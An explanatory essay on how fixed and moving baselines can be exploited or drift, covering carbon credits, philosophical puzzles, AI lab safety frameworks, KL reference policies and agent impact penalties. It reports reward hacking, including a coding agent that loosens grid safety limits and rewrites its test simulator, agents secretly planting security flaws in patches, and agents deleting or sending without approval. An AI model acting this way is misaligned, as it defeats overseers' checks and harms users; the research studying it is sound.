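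In *The Dynamic Effects of Educational Accountability* (2016), Hugh Macartney tested for the ratchet effect in North Carolina, which paid bonuses to school staff if pupils' scores exceeded a target based on their earlier scores. A high score in fifth grade therefore made the sixth-grade target harder. This mattered to schools that taught children up to eighth grade, but not to those whose pupils left after fifth. Macartney compared the two kinds of school before and after the scheme began, and found that schools distorted their efforts less when they had fewer years left with the same pupils, as the ratchet effect predicts. The design is persuasive because both kinds of school faced the same formula and differed mainly in who would have to meet the later target.

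### What has been tried

The simplest remedy is a fixed baseline that participants cannot influence. The UNFCCC's *CDM EB 65 Press Highlights* (2011) reports that the CDM's board adopted a stricter method for HFC-23 in November 2011. The new method set the waste rate for calculating credits at 1%, whatever a plant's own history. For a plant capped at 3%, this cut credits by two thirds and removed any reward for a waste rate above 1%. But projects kept the old rules until their current crediting periods ended, according to a statement by campaigners on PR Newswire. From May 2013, before most of those periods had ended, the European Union barred its companies from using the credits.

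A fixed baseline can still be wrong, and in the Brazilian forests it quickly went out of date. Updating it solves that problem but brings back the ratchet. In the New England program, by contrast, the baseline was meant to keep moving, and the mills profited by holding it in place.

Having an outsider set the baseline removes the developer's temptation to exaggerate it. Verra took over setting forest baselines under a method it published in November 2023. Wood Central's *REDD+ Credits Oversold 11-Fold, but Four in Five Cut Deforestation* reports that by 2026 the old methods had largely been retired, but the new ones were not fully in use. There is therefore no comparable record yet of how well the new methods work. The outsider also needs a reason to be strict. Yeo (2015) explains in *Russian industry paid to increase emissions under UN carbon credits scheme* that Russia's government had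 little reason to be, because the collapse of Soviet industry had already brought the country well below its emissions target.

Even a strict regulator who knows the true baseline may end up granting credits it wanted to refuse. Calel (2011), in *Perverse incentives under the CDM*, imagines a developer who would build a dirty plant only if it could earn credits for cleaning it up. Suppose the plant emits 100 units, or 10 with an incinerator, and the developer's next best project emits 5. The regulator would prefer to refuse credits so that the developer chooses the project that emits 5. But once the plant exists, refusing credits leaves emissions at 100 and granting them cuts emissions to 10, so the regulator grants them. The developer expects this and builds the plant. Calel concludes that regulators must be able to commit in advance, or else pay for the cleanup directly through a fund.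 The CDM did make one such commitment by excluding refrigerant plants built after the baseline years.

Swinfield and colleagues think outside assessors and tighter rules are needed but not enough. They want certifiers to issue credits only afterwards, by measuring projects against what happened in credible comparison areas. Such a baseline adjusts to a drought or a new government policy without depending on anyone's forecast. However, West and colleagues warn that suitable areas may run out, and that somebody could deliberately damage them to make a project look better. The Colombian project whose result changed sign shows how much can depend on the matching procedure, so the certifier would have to fix that procedure before seeing the results.

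Basing a worker's target on colleagues' output also weakens the ratchet, because the worker cannot lower the target by slowing down individually. In Roy's machine shop, however, the workers had already agreed to slow down together.

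## Where can a long series of small improvements lead?

In the carbon schemes and the machine shop, somebody gained by influencing the baseline. A baseline that resets at every step can also allow a large loss when nobody is trying to exploit it. Suppose a manufacturer may make each new version of a product up to 1% worse than the last. If every version uses the whole allowance, the quality after 100 versions, as a share of the original, is

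0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.37.

All 100 versions comply with the rule. If the rule instead forbids any version more than 5% worse than the first, the fifth version still complies because it is 4.9% worse. The sixth would be 5.9% worse, so the process stops after five steps.

A smaller allowance only delays the decline. At 0.1% per version, quality takes 1,000 versions to fall to 37%, and a manufacturer that releases versions ten times as often reaches that level as soon as it would with a 1% allowance. These figures assume the worst case, in which every version uses the full allowance. If each version were equally likely to be 1% better or 1% worse, the hundredth would typically be within about 10% of the first. But a manufacturer that saves money by using the allowance has a reason to use it every time. A quality test that cannot detect losses below 1% has the same effect as a rule that permits them. Small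 losses can compound in the same way when AI developers keep replacing their reference policy with the latest model during training.

If each step really raises the outcome's value V, the end is better than the start. A series of apparent improvements can end worse than it began only if some of the comparisons are wrong, or if the comparisons don't fit together into a single ranking. Philosophers disagree about which of these explains two well-known puzzles.

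### The self-torturer

Quinn (1990), in *The puzzle of the self-torturer*, imagined a man wearing a device that runs electric current through his body. Its dial has settings from 0 (off) to 1,000. Each week the man may turn it up by one setting, but he can never turn it down. He cannot feel the difference between neighboring settings, and each turn earns him $10,000 (White, 2017), so one more turn always looks like an improvement. By setting 1,000, he is in so much pain that he would return all $10 million to have the device switched off. *The Puzzle of the Self-Torturer* (2011), a blog post on the case, explains that he can try out all the settings once a week, so he doesn't lack information.

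One response is that some of his pairwise judgments are wrong. If avoiding the pain at setting 1,000 is worth more than $10 million to him, the average turn costs him more than $10,000, so at least one turn must cost more than it pays. For example, if avoiding the pain at setting n is worth 15n² dollars, the average turn costs him $15,000.

| Setting | Money received | Cost of the pain | Net gain |
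|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | $1.00 million | $0.15 million | $0.85 million |
| 333 | $3.33 million | $1.66 million | $1.67 million |
| 667 | $6.67 million | $6.67 million | About 0 |
| 1,000 | $10.00 million | $15.00 million | −$5.00 million |

The turn from 333 to 334 costs $10,005 and is the first one not worth taking. Even the last turn costs less than $30,000, so if the man cannot feel a cost below that amount, he never notices the cost of any single turn.

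On this view, the stepwise baseline fails because the measurements are too coarse. With an accurate measure of pain, the man would stop at 333. With his actual senses, he counts a gain of $10,000 at each of a thousand steps. If he instead compared each setting with 0, he would stop within a few dozen settings of the best one, even with the same senses, because an error of up to $30,000 matters little when the total cost is in the millions. The argument requires an exchange rate between pain and money, and commenters on the blog post disputed whether there is one.

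Another response is to accept that "better than" is not transitive here: 1 is better than 0, 2 is better than 1, and so on up to 1,000, but 0 is better than 1,000. No function V can represent these preferences, because if V rose at every turn, it would be higher at 1,000 than at 0. The stepwise and starting-state baselines then lead to opposite conclusions, and more accurate measurements would not remove the conflict.

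The usual objection is that such a person can be exploited. At setting 1,000, the man would pay his $10 million to have the device switched off. If he then started again, he could repeat the cycle forever, enduring pain and gaining nothing, much as a society can under the compensation tests of welfare economics. MacIntosh (2010), in *Intransitive Preferences, Vagueness, and the Structure of Procrastination*, rejects this "money pump" argument and denies that choosing from intransitive preferences is irrational. If the man's preferences are intransitive, MacIntosh thinks he should go to 1,000, since no turn makes him worse off than he was just before it. An agent with a stepwise baseline would reason the same way, which is a good reason not to give it that baseline alone.

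Quinn's solution is to choose a reasonable stopping point in advance and keep to it. When the man gets there, one more turn will still look better. But Quinn argues that the man foresaw this temptation when he made the plan, so it gives him no new reason to abandon the plan. The stopping point need not be exact. In the example, stopping at 300 leaves him only about $17,000 short of the best result.

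The Varsity (2009), a student newspaper, reported on a talk by Sergio Tenenbaum about a paper he wrote with Diana Raffman. In their view, the man has the vague goal of a life without much pain, and no single turn defeats that goal, but a long series does. Both solutions add a limit on the total change to the step-by-step comparison. That limit must be measured from a fixed reference, such as setting 0.

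### Mere addition

Derek Parfit's *Reasons and Persons* gives an argument whose steps are changes to a whole population. Suppose ten people each have a well-being of 100, where anything above 0 is a life worth living. Another ten people then come into existence with a well-being of 40 each, without affecting the first ten. The result seems no worse, since nobody has lost anything and the new people are glad to be alive. Then everyone moves to 75. This seems better, because it raises total and average well-being and removes the inequality.

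| Population | People and their well-being | Total |
|---|---|---|
| A | 10 at 100 | 1,000 |
| A+ | 10 at 100 and 10 at 40 | 1,400 |
| B | 20 at 75 | 1,500 |
| After ten such rounds | 10,240 at 5.6 | About 57,700 |

Each round doubles the population and lowers everybody's well-being by a quarter. After enough rounds, the population is enormous and people's lives are barely worth living. Parfit used the name "repugnant conclusion" for the claim that such a population would be better than A, and most people reject that claim.

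On critical-level theories, adding the new people makes things worse, because a life counts as an improvement only if its well-being is above some level, say 60. A then scores 10 × (100 − 60) = 400, A+ scores 200 and B scores 300, so even an agent with a stepwise baseline would refuse to go from A to A+. But this theory also counts ten extra people at 40 as a loss of 200 and one extra person in torment at −50 as a loss of only 110, so it ranks adding the tormented person above adding the ten. Other philosophers, including Michael Huemer and Torbjörn Tännsjö, accept the repugnant conclusion and argue that intuitions about very large numbers are unreliable. If they are right, the steps were real improvements and an agent with a stepwise baseline made no mistake in taking them.

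Larry Temkin has argued that "better than" may not be transitive, because different considerations matter in different comparisons. Adding the extra people makes nobody worse off, which counts in favor of A+ over A. It does not count in favor of B over A, because in B the first ten people have lost 25 each. On this view, a judgment about each step does not settle how the last population compares with the first.

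Parfit later favored a less radical answer. Some populations may be only imprecisely comparable, so that neither is better and they are not exactly equal either. "Not worse than" is then not transitive, even if "better than" is. Suppose a lake is scored for clarity and fish, and one state is better than another only when both scores are higher. Moving from 50 and 50 to 40 and 60 is not a worsening, nor is moving from there to 49 and 45. But 49 and 45 is worse than the original on both scores. A rule that accepts any change that is not a worsening would allow both moves. Requiring a definite improvement at each step would block the first move, but it would also block many harmless changes.

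A planner could also set a limit in advance, for example that none of the first ten people may fall below 90. The planner could then accept A+ but not the move to B. That would leave an inequality most people want to remove, so the planner has to explain why keeping to the limit matters more than removing the inequality.

### Forgetting the starting point

Sometimes a baseline shifts without anyone deciding to reset it, because the people who remember it retire. The fisheries scientist Daniel Pauly called this "shifting baseline syndrome" in a 1995 essay. He argued that each generation of scientists takes the fish stocks at the start of its careers as normal and measures later changes from there. If stocks fall by 30% during each of four successive careers, every scientist sees a 30% decline, but the total decline is 76%.

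In 2005, Andrea Sáenz-Arroyo and colleagues published interviews with 108 fishers from three generations around the Gulf of California. The oldest fishers named five times as many depleted species as the youngest, and on their best days they had landed up to 25 times as many Gulf grouper. Few of the young fishers realized that large fish had ever been common.

Interviews alone can't rule out that old people exaggerate the past. Sarah Papworth and colleagues therefore argued in 2009 that a test of the syndrome must also use biological data to show that a change occurred and that people's accounts are consistent with it. They examined what 50 residents of a Yorkshire village believed about changes in local bird populations. They found signs that knowledge of past conditions was being lost between generations, and that some individuals wrongly believed present conditions had existed earlier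 in their own lives.

Photographs are less vulnerable to errors of memory. Loren McClenachan used old pictures of tourists with their catches in the Florida Keys to estimate that the average weight of a trophy fish fell from 19.9 kilograms in 1956 to 2.3 kilograms in 2007. The price of a trip stayed about the same after inflation, which suggests that customers judged a good catch by current standards. They may also have been paying mainly for a day at sea.

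Pauly wanted scientists to use historical accounts as data. Records give later observers a fixed baseline, but they don't show which date to choose. People were fishing the Florida Keys long before 1956.

### Risk added to what is already available

AI developers and regulators use a moving baseline when they measure marginal risk, the risk a model adds beyond what people can already do with other tools. The case for this measure is that it isolates the effect of the decision at hand. If anyone can download a model that explains how to break into a computer, withholding a similar model denies defenders a tool and barely hinders attackers. Strict safeguards could increase total risk by driving users to a competitor that does not monitor misuse. In 2024, Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and colleagues argued for judging openly released models by marginal risk. They found that studies of these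 models' dangers often failed to compare them with existing technology, such as web search.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) combines fixed and moving baselines. It covers capabilities that could contribute to thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, and classes the dangerous ones as High or Critical. A model's biological capability is High if the model gives a novice meaningful help in creating a known threat, beyond what unlimited access to the tools available in 2021 would provide. Help from models released since then does not raise that baseline, so a model can be High even if it is no more useful to a novice than its competitors. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, written to meet legal requirements in California and the European Union, uses the same 2021 baseline.

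The baseline can move when OpenAI decides how strong the safeguards must be. Its safety advisers consider the risk from other developers' models as well as the company's own. If another developer releases a High or Critical system without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may lower its requirements in that area. It must first rigorously confirm that this has happened, and it must meet three conditions:

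- It judges that the change does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm.
- It publicly acknowledges the change.
- It keeps its safeguards more protective than the other developer's and shares information to support this claim.

Fortune (2025) reported criticism of this policy when it appeared, including from Max Tegmark, president of the Future of Life Institute.

The last condition would stop two developers who both followed it from undercutting each other, since neither could go below the other. It would protect less well against a series of careless newcomers. Suppose perfect safeguards score 100 and OpenAI starts at 90. If competitors release comparable models with scores of 60, 40 and 20, the condition alone would allow OpenAI to go down to 61, then 41, then 21.

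The condition on overall risk is stricter, but OpenAI does not give a number for "meaningfully" or limit the total of successive changes. Suppose the yearly chance of a catastrophe is 1%, and developers treat an increase of up to a tenth of the existing risk as negligible. Ten releases could then raise the chance to 2.6%, and 25 could raise it to 10.8%. A fixed ceiling of 1.5% would allow four releases with the largest negligible increase and block the fifth.

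Marginal risk also understates what several developers do together. Suppose two companies have each released a model that lets an attacker cause the same disaster, and either model would be enough. Withdrawing only one model would change nothing, so the marginal risk of each is zero, although together the companies are responsible for the whole risk. This is the problem of Jim and Joe, in which a second attacker was ready to do at least as much harm. A company deciding by itself may be right to ignore a risk it can't reduce. Regulators can act on both companies, so they should compare the present situation with one in which neither model is available.

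The EU's code of practice contains a different comparison. *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) sets out safety measures for the most capable models, and developers can sign it to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. A signatory can reduce some of its obligations if its model is "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model. *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, an encyclopedia article on the code, says the signatory may then skip independent external evaluation, but only if the reference model has already been shown to comply. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* adds that the signatory does not have to publish summaries of its safety framework and model report for such a model.

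This is a safer baseline than a competitor's unprotected model because the reference must meet the code's standards. Samwald and colleagues also require the new model to score no higher than the reference on relevant benchmarks, beyond a negligible margin of error. Scores can still drift upward if each exempted model can serve as the reference for the next. With a margin of 1%, the twentieth model in the chain could score 22% higher than the last independently evaluated model. Regulators could prevent this by accepting only independently evaluated models as references. Requiring the reference to comply with the code is not enough by itself, since an exempted model also complies.

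OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) announced in August that the company would revise the Preparedness Framework after slowing some training to strengthen safeguards. In September, according to *Path to Astra*, OpenAI still used the existing framework to classify its Astra model as Critical for cybersecurity, its first model at that level. The clause on other developers also covers Critical systems, so OpenAI could have grounds to lower its safeguards if a competitor released a similar model with weaker ones.

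## Which baselines are used to train and judge AI models now?

Developers who train language models also must choose between a fixed and a moving baseline. After a model has learned from text and worked examples, they usually improve it with reinforcement learning, in which a scoring system rewards the model's answers. A model trained on the reward alone may learn to exploit errors in the scoring system. Developers therefore typically add a penalty for moving away from a reference policy, an earlier version of the model.

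In the notation of *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), slightly simplified, training maximizes

E[r(x, y)] − β · KL(π ‖ π₀)

where r(x, y) is the reward for answer y to prompt x, π is the current policy, π₀ is the reference policy and β sets the strength of the penalty. KL, the Kullback-Leibler divergence, is the average of ln(π(y|x)/π₀(y|x)) over the answers the model now gives. It is 0 if the two policies are the same and grows as the model favors answers that the reference would rarely have given. The formula resembles an impact penalty, but its baseline is a way of behaving and not a state of the world. The penalty falls on a model that learns to avoid a mistake as well as on one that learns to make it.

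*A Quantitative Characterization of Forgetting in Post-Training* (2026) gives the exact solution, in which the best policy multiplies the reference's probability for each answer by e^(r/β) and rescales the results to add up to 1. Suppose the reference answers a medical question confidently 10% of the time and cautiously 90% of the time, and the reward is 1 for a confident answer and 0 for a cautious one. With β = 1, the confident answer has a weight of 0.1 × e ≈ 0.27 and the cautious one 0.9, so the best policy is confident 23% of the time. With β = 0.1, the confident answer's weight is about 2,200, so the best policy is almost always confident. An answer that the reference never gives has a weight of 0, however large its reward.

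### Fixed and moving references

Developers usually freeze a snapshot of the model just before reinforcement learning begins and use it as the reference, as *Performance Foundations of Parallel & Distributed Reasoning Language Models* (2026) explains. This is a starting-state baseline for behavior, and it protects only what the snapshot could already do. *Endogenous Forgetting in RL Post-Training* (2026) studies abilities that models lose during training. It found that penalizing departures from the reference led to smaller gains and more forgetting than replay, which brings earlier material back into training. The penalty worked better for programming problems, nearly all of which the original model could already solve at least once in 64 attempts.

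A fixed reference can also slow training. In *Scaling Up RL*, Liu, Diao and colleagues (2025) at NVIDIA trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model. As the model moved away from the reference, the penalty for doing so came to dominate the objective and the updates shrank. When scores on a separate set of problems fell or stopped rising, the researchers replaced the reference with a recent snapshot of the model and cleared the optimizer's record of earlier updates. After eight successive runs, average scores had risen by 14.7% in mathematics, 13.9% in programming, 25.1% in science, 18.1% in following instructions and 54.8% on logic puzzles.

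These gains came from the whole program, which also added new data and changed the reward. On the easier puzzles, the original model had often failed only because it put its answers in the wrong format. The best evidence for resetting is that programming scores dropped sharply when the researchers continued the first run past its end, but the model went on improving after a reset. The reset also cleared the optimizer, though, and that may have mattered more than changing the reference. *Efficient Multilingual Reasoning Transfer via Progressive Code-Switching* (2026) reports that performance fell substantially without resets and the penalty, but the experiment removed both together, so it doesn't isolate the effect of resets.

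Resetting the reference also weakens the penalty. Suppose the developers train the medical model until it reaches the best policy for β = 1, make that policy the new reference, and repeat the process.

| Round | Confident answers | Divergence from latest reference | Divergence from original |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 23% | 0.07 | 0.07 |
| 2 | 45% | 0.12 | 0.41 |
| 3 | 69% | 0.12 | 1.00 |
| 4 | 86% | 0.08 | 1.58 |
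| 5 | 94% | 0.04 | 1.96 |

No round moves the model by more than 0.12, but after five rounds it nearly always gives an answer that was rare at the start. Five rounds with β = 1 lead to the same policy as a single round with β = 0.2. Real training usually doesn't reach the best policy, so each reset would add less drift than in the table.

Liu and colleagues set β at only 0.0001, so their penalty was weak even between resets. They tracked divergence from the current reference, so it returned to zero at every reset, and they did not report how far the final model was from the original.

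Other work suggests why that distance matters. *What Broke & Why* (2026) describes runs in which the reward rises steadily and the divergence from a frozen reference keeps growing, while scores on held-out questions fall, typically between steps 100 and 300. It advises keeping the original reference and either strengthening the penalty, with β at 0.001 or more, or stopping earlier. A team that reset the reference every 100 steps would partly lose this warning, because the divergence would restart from zero each time. *Robust Policy Optimization to Prevent Catastrophic Forgetting* (2026) finds that safety and helpfulness both decline as fine-tuned models move away from their starting points. Helpfulness nearly collapsed at a divergence of about 0.3 per token (a word or part of a word).

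Drift can also make a model's reasoning harder to read. *On Language Drift during RLVR Post-Training* (2026) compares training on worked examples with reinforcement learning on tasks that a program can check. When the task was new to the model, its language drifted further under reinforcement learning. Models of the same type that started from different random seeds also became less legible to each other. The paper proves that drift is bounded under training on examples but not under reinforcement learning, where limiting drift also limits the reward. Developers who monitor a model by reading its reasoning may therefore have to give up some performance to keep that reasoning readable.

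Some methods move the reference gradually instead of freezing it or replacing it outright. *Learn Your Reference Model for Real Good Alignment* (2024) includes a version in which the reference moves a fraction of the way towards the current model at every step, and *EMA Policy Gradient* (2026) uses a similar moving average. This avoids sudden jumps, but it doesn't limit the total change because the reference still follows the model. *DAPO* (2025) drops the penalty altogether, on the grounds that a model learning to reason at length can end up far from its starting point anyway. Liu and colleagues reply that this argument is often made about models not previously trained on worked examples. Their own model could already reason coherently, and a small penalty helped keep its training stable.

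### Accepting only tested improvements

A divergence penalty limits how much a model changes without checking whether the change is good. Safe policy improvement adds that check. Developers accept a new policy only if it is at least as good as the old one with a stated probability:

P(V(new) ≥ V(old)) ≥ 1 − δ

where δ is the risk of error they will accept. If the evidence falls short, they keep the old policy.

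Suppose the old policy succeeds at 60% of its tasks, δ is 5%, and a new policy succeeds in 70 of 100 trials. A standard statistical bound subtracts √(ln(1/δ)/(2n)) from the measured success rate, where n is the number of trials. With 100 trials the margin is 12 percentage points, so the developers can be confident only that the true rate is above 58%, and they keep the old policy. If the new policy succeeds in 700 of 1,000 trials, the margin shrinks to 4 points and they can accept it.

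Trying a new policy may be dangerous, so developers often have only records of what happened under the old one. They can estimate the new policy's results by giving more weight to the recorded actions that it would take more often than the old one did. The estimate becomes less reliable as the policies diverge, so in practice this method also favors small changes.

Each accepted policy becomes the baseline for the next, and the errors can add up. With a 5% risk of error at each of 20 independent updates, the chance that at least one makes the policy worse could reach 64%. Testing every candidate against the first policy as well would limit the total loss.

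### Better on the proxy, worse on the goal

The test is only as reliable as the measure of V. In *Correlated Proxies*, Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024) study agents that maximize a proxy because nobody can write down the true reward. They require a proxy to correlate with the true reward in the situations that arise under a base policy, such as typical human behavior. Reward hacking occurs when a policy optimized for the proxy earns less true reward than the base policy.

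In one simulation, a few self-driving cars help regulate traffic. The true goal is to reduce total commuting time, and the proxy is average speed. In ordinary traffic, commutes are shorter when average speed is higher. But an agent that maximizes average speed blocks the on-ramps, so cars already on the highway move freely while the others wait indefinitely.

The base policy rules out proxies that were never sensible, such as the true reward with its sign reversed. It also sets the level below which a result counts as hacking, so a mediocre policy that still beats the base policy does not count.

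Laidlaw and colleagues prove a lower limit on the true improvement:

true gain ≥ (1/c) · [proxy gain − √((1 − c²) · χ²)]

Here c is the correlation, both gains are in standard deviations of the rewards under the base policy, and χ² measures how differently the two policies distribute their time over states and actions. If c is 0.8, the proxy rises by 1 and χ² is 1, the true reward must rise by at least (1 − 0.6)/0.8 = 0.5. If χ² is 4 instead, the lower bound is −0.25, so the true reward may have fallen. This result protects against a faulty goal, unlike safe policy improvement, which addresses the problem of too few trials.

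The usual penalty for language models compares only the actions that the trained policy and the base policy choose in each situation. By that measure, a controller that gives a diabetic patient slightly less insulin each time stays close to the base policy, even though the patient's glucose ends up far outside the healthy range. Laidlaw and colleagues therefore also penalized differences in the states the agent visits. The table gives the true reward in their five environments (higher is better).

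| | Base policy | Proxy, no penalty | Usual KL penalty | Best penalty tested |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic (thousands) | −2.28 | −57.38 | −1.33 | −1.15 |
| Pandemic restrictions | −12.26 | −29.57 | −12.20 | −10.24 |
| Insulin doses (thousands) | −72.6 | −599.0 | −73.4 | −47.6 |
| Language model | 16.37 | 9.16 | 16.81 | 16.94 |
| Watering tomatoes | 5.86 | 2.35 | 6.33 | 9.17 |

Without a penalty, the agent did worse than the base policy every time. The usual penalty prevented the large losses but brought almost no improvement in the pandemic and insulin simulations. Penalizing differences in the states visited gave the best results, except for the language model, where this penalty is equivalent to the usual one. The results for each penalty are from the weight that earned the most true reward, which designers could not normally observe. For the language model, the "true" reward was the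 score from a larger reward model, not a human judgment.

The guarantee also covers only policies that stick to actions the base policy sometimes takes, so it does not apply to an agent that finds a completely new way to improve things.

### The world without the agent

Laidlaw and colleagues leave the choice of base policy open. Marklund and colleagues object that doing worse than a very good base policy need not be harmful, and that a single reference gives no scale for how bad a result is. Their *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* therefore measures harm on a scale between two values. The baseline value is the value when no agent is deployed. The orthogonal value is the value when events are statistically independent of people's preferences and come from the probability distribution with the shortest description in a chosen programming language.

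Performance V is η-catastrophic, for η between 0 and 1, if

V ≤ η · V(orthogonal) + (1 − η) · V(baseline).

An η of 0 means the agent did no better than having no agent at all, and an η of 1 means it eliminated the baseline's entire advantage over an arbitrary world.

Their toy grid has 48 × 48 squares, and its opposite edges join. People want to reach one square and avoid another. The reward for a square s is

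e^(−d₁²/50) − e^(−d₂²/50)

where d₁ and d₂ are its distances from the wanted and unwanted squares. Past human work has brought the state fairly close to the wanted square, and continued work moves it one square closer with a probability of 0.8 at each step. With a discount factor of 0.9, this gives the baseline value of about 7.8, of which the starting state accounts for 4.1 and further human progress for 3.7.

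Someone who chose squares without knowing people's preferences would be equally likely to land near the wanted square or the unwanted one, so the average reward and the orthogonal value are both 0. Performance of 3.9 or less is 0.5-catastrophic. An agent that froze the grid in its starting state would destroy nothing, but its total of 4.1 would still put it 47% of the way from the baseline value to the orthogonal value. The definition treats preventing people's further progress the same as damaging what they already have.

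Marklund and colleagues use the computer game Minecraft, where players build cities out of blocks, to illustrate a loss that people would see as a catastrophe. They make no such claim about a loss on this grid. The Minecraft world has a billion cells, each of which can hold any of 440 types of block. A distribution that chooses every block at random takes only 12 symbols of the programming language Python to describe. Another simple distribution fills the whole world with air. Nobody could describe a park or an elaborate building in so few symbols, so a world drawn from the simplest distribution would almost certainly contain nothing that the players had built. It would also lack anything they detest. For a player with a phobia of spiders, a city of giant spiders would be worse than no city, but describing one would also take more than 12 symbols.

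This argument is informal, and it depends on the programming language. Someone could design a language in which the ideal city has the shortest description of all, and the orthogonal value would then be the best possible. Marklund and colleagues regard such languages as pathological and expect the argument to hold for every language in common use. They leave open why states with short descriptions in ordinary languages are so rarely desirable. The definition also makes sense only if the baseline value is higher than the orthogonal value. They think this is typical because people have improved their surroundings and because humans evolved to need what the Earth provides, such as oxygen. The first reason is also why Shah and colleagues could infer preferences from the state of a room.

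The definition is also limited because it judges a design by its average result. If the baseline value is 50 and the orthogonal value is 0, a design that achieves 60 nine times out of ten and 0 otherwise averages 54, so it counts as beneficial despite a one-in-ten chance of ending with 0.

Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) used a different lower reference in an earlier paper, *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*. They compared the present with what a highly capable agent would bring about if it pursued a goal unrelated to human preferences. They later abandoned this reference because it depends on what such an agent would achieve in a particular environment. Their example is a coding agent that runs the software for an energy grid. Its proxy reward rises when there are fewer outages and when the software passes simulated tests. Most outages are protective shutdowns, so the agent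 loosens the safety limits that trigger them and rewrites the simulator so that the tests still pass. An agent that did nothing, or acted at random, would leave the grid roughly as safe as it is now.

The paper proves that a safe fixed goal for a fully capable agent can require an enormous amount of information about what people want. The minimum, in bits, is

(1/p) · [v · log₂(v/u) + (1 − v) · log₂((1 − v)/(1 − u))]

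where v is the value below which a result counts as catastrophic, u is a low value close to what an unrelated goal would achieve, and p is the highest probability with which the agent could bring about any one specific outcome. If v is 0.5, u is 0.01 and p is one in a million, the designers need at least 2.3 million bits. That is only about 290 kilobytes, but Marklund and colleagues expect realistic cases to need vastly more, because describing a single outcome might take terabytes.

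The proof assumes that learning how good one outcome is reveals nothing about the value of any other. People who want to avoid one blackout usually want to avoid similar ones, so the requirement in practice could be much smaller. A second version of the theorem puts outcomes into groups of equal value. Marklund and colleagues argue that this would not help much if similar outcomes tend to be unreachable together.

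Their remedy is to penalize the agent for diverging from policies that use no information about the environment or the goal, much as language model training uses a reference policy. They prove that, however little the designers can communicate about their preferences, some proxy and some strength of penalty would let the agent beat the present baseline. The proof assumes that some of those uninformed policies could turn out better than others, and it does not show how strong the penalty has to be.

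### Agents that use tools

In the version of attainable utility preservation that Overman and Bayati built for language models, the strength of the penalty changes while the agent works. From the available actions, the system picks the one with the highest value of

U(a) − λ · Σᵢ |qᵢ(a) − qᵢ(a₀)|

where U is the agent's own score for action a, qᵢ is the score from overseer i and a₀ is a cautious baseline action. After each choice, the weight changes by the rule

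new λ = λ + k(ℓ − α)

where ℓ is 1 if the action did harm and 0 if it did not, α is the target rate of harm and k is the step size. With k = 0.3 and α = 10%, a harmful action raises λ by 0.27 and a harmless one lowers it by 0.03, so one harmful action balances nine harmless ones.

Overman and Bayati tested the method on 300 real software problems. For each problem, an agent wrote a quick, a medium and a thorough patch, and the quick patch served as the baseline action. Half the time, they secretly told the agent to hide a security flaw in the thorough patch. A weaker model then scored each patch ten times, each time with a few random files from the project for context.

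| Rule for choosing a patch | Flawed patches deployed | Problems solved |
|---|---|---|
| Always the quick patch | 0% | 12.0% |
| Target of 5% | 5.0% | 14.3% |
| Target of 10% | 9.7% | 15.3% |
| Target of 25% | 21.0% | 19.7% |
| Always the thorough patch | 55.0% | 29.0% |

The actual rates stayed close to the targets, but safety meant losing much of the benefit of the thorough patches. With a target of 10%, the system kept only 3.3 of the 17 percentage points by which the thorough patches outperformed the quick ones. Nearly half of the thorough patches had no planted flaws, so overseers who were better at telling which patches were flawed could have kept more of the benefit.

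Performance fell less in a text-based adventure game in which players can lie, steal or hurt others. The game has no option to do nothing, so the baseline was the available action with the fewest ethical violations. Without the penalty, the agent averaged 54.0 points and a violation rate of 21.5%. With a target violation rate of 10%, it averaged 49.0 points and a rate of 10.9%. Always taking the baseline action earned 35.0 points.

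The method treats the target as an allowance, so λ keeps falling during a long safe stretch until something goes wrong or the penalty disappears. Overman and Bayati acknowledge that this makes the method poorly suited to rare catastrophes. Their guarantee also assumes that the baseline action is harmless. In its basic form, it further assumes that the system learns after every action whether that action did harm.

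Other researchers look for individual changes that nobody asked for. For *Small Agents Should Know What Their Tools Do*, Kovalenko and Redchych (2026) built a simulated office with a calendar, a mailbox and a task list. Each tool is labeled by whether it only reads information, makes a correctable change or does something irreversible. Sending an email counts as irreversible because the recipients may already have read it. In the main test, a small open model, Qwen3-4B, made 94 deletions and sends without waiting for the user's confirmation. The baseline is what the user approved, so an unapproved deletion counts as a violation even if the user would have been glad of it.

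To find wasted actions, Kovalenko and Redchych replay the same series of tool calls with one call left out. If the replay reaches the same final state without new errors, the call counts as unnecessary. This differs from the stepwise baseline because the agent's later calls stay in the replay. The problem of the second attacker can arise here too. If an agent marks the same task as complete twice, leaving out either call changes nothing, although one of them was needed. Removing one call and then testing the remaining calls in the shortened series avoids this mistake.

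More capable agents also make unwanted changes. Kovalenko and Redchych cite ClawsBench, a 2026 benchmark in which agents working with mock email, calendar and document services took unsafe actions in 7% to 33% of runs. They also cite a 2026 study in which leading agents repeated an action, such as a payment or a message, in 56% to 74% of episodes. These episodes were designed to be hard, with either the result of the first attempt still unknown or the same request arriving twice.

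*Human-Guided Harm Recovery for Computer Use Agents* (Li, CH-Wang and colleagues, 2026) asks only that, after an agent has done damage, the computer be returned to a safe state, which need not be the state before the accident. In the paper's example, an agent installs a software update that turns out to be malicious. Restoring an old backup might bring the computer closest to its earlier condition, but the user could lose recent work. Stopping the malicious program and disconnecting the network is quicker.

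Li and colleagues collected 1,130 comparisons between recovery plans and found that people generally preferred fast, narrowly targeted repairs to thorough ones. They used these judgments to train a model that ranks an agent's proposed plans, and tested it on 50 tasks. Human judges rated the resulting recoveries 120 Elo points above those of the unaided agent, equivalent to winning about two in three comparisons. But when two people judged the same pair of plans, they agreed only slightly more often than chance would predict (a Cohen's kappa of 0.15, where 1 is perfect agreement). The ranking model therefore reflects an average preference that many individual users may not share.
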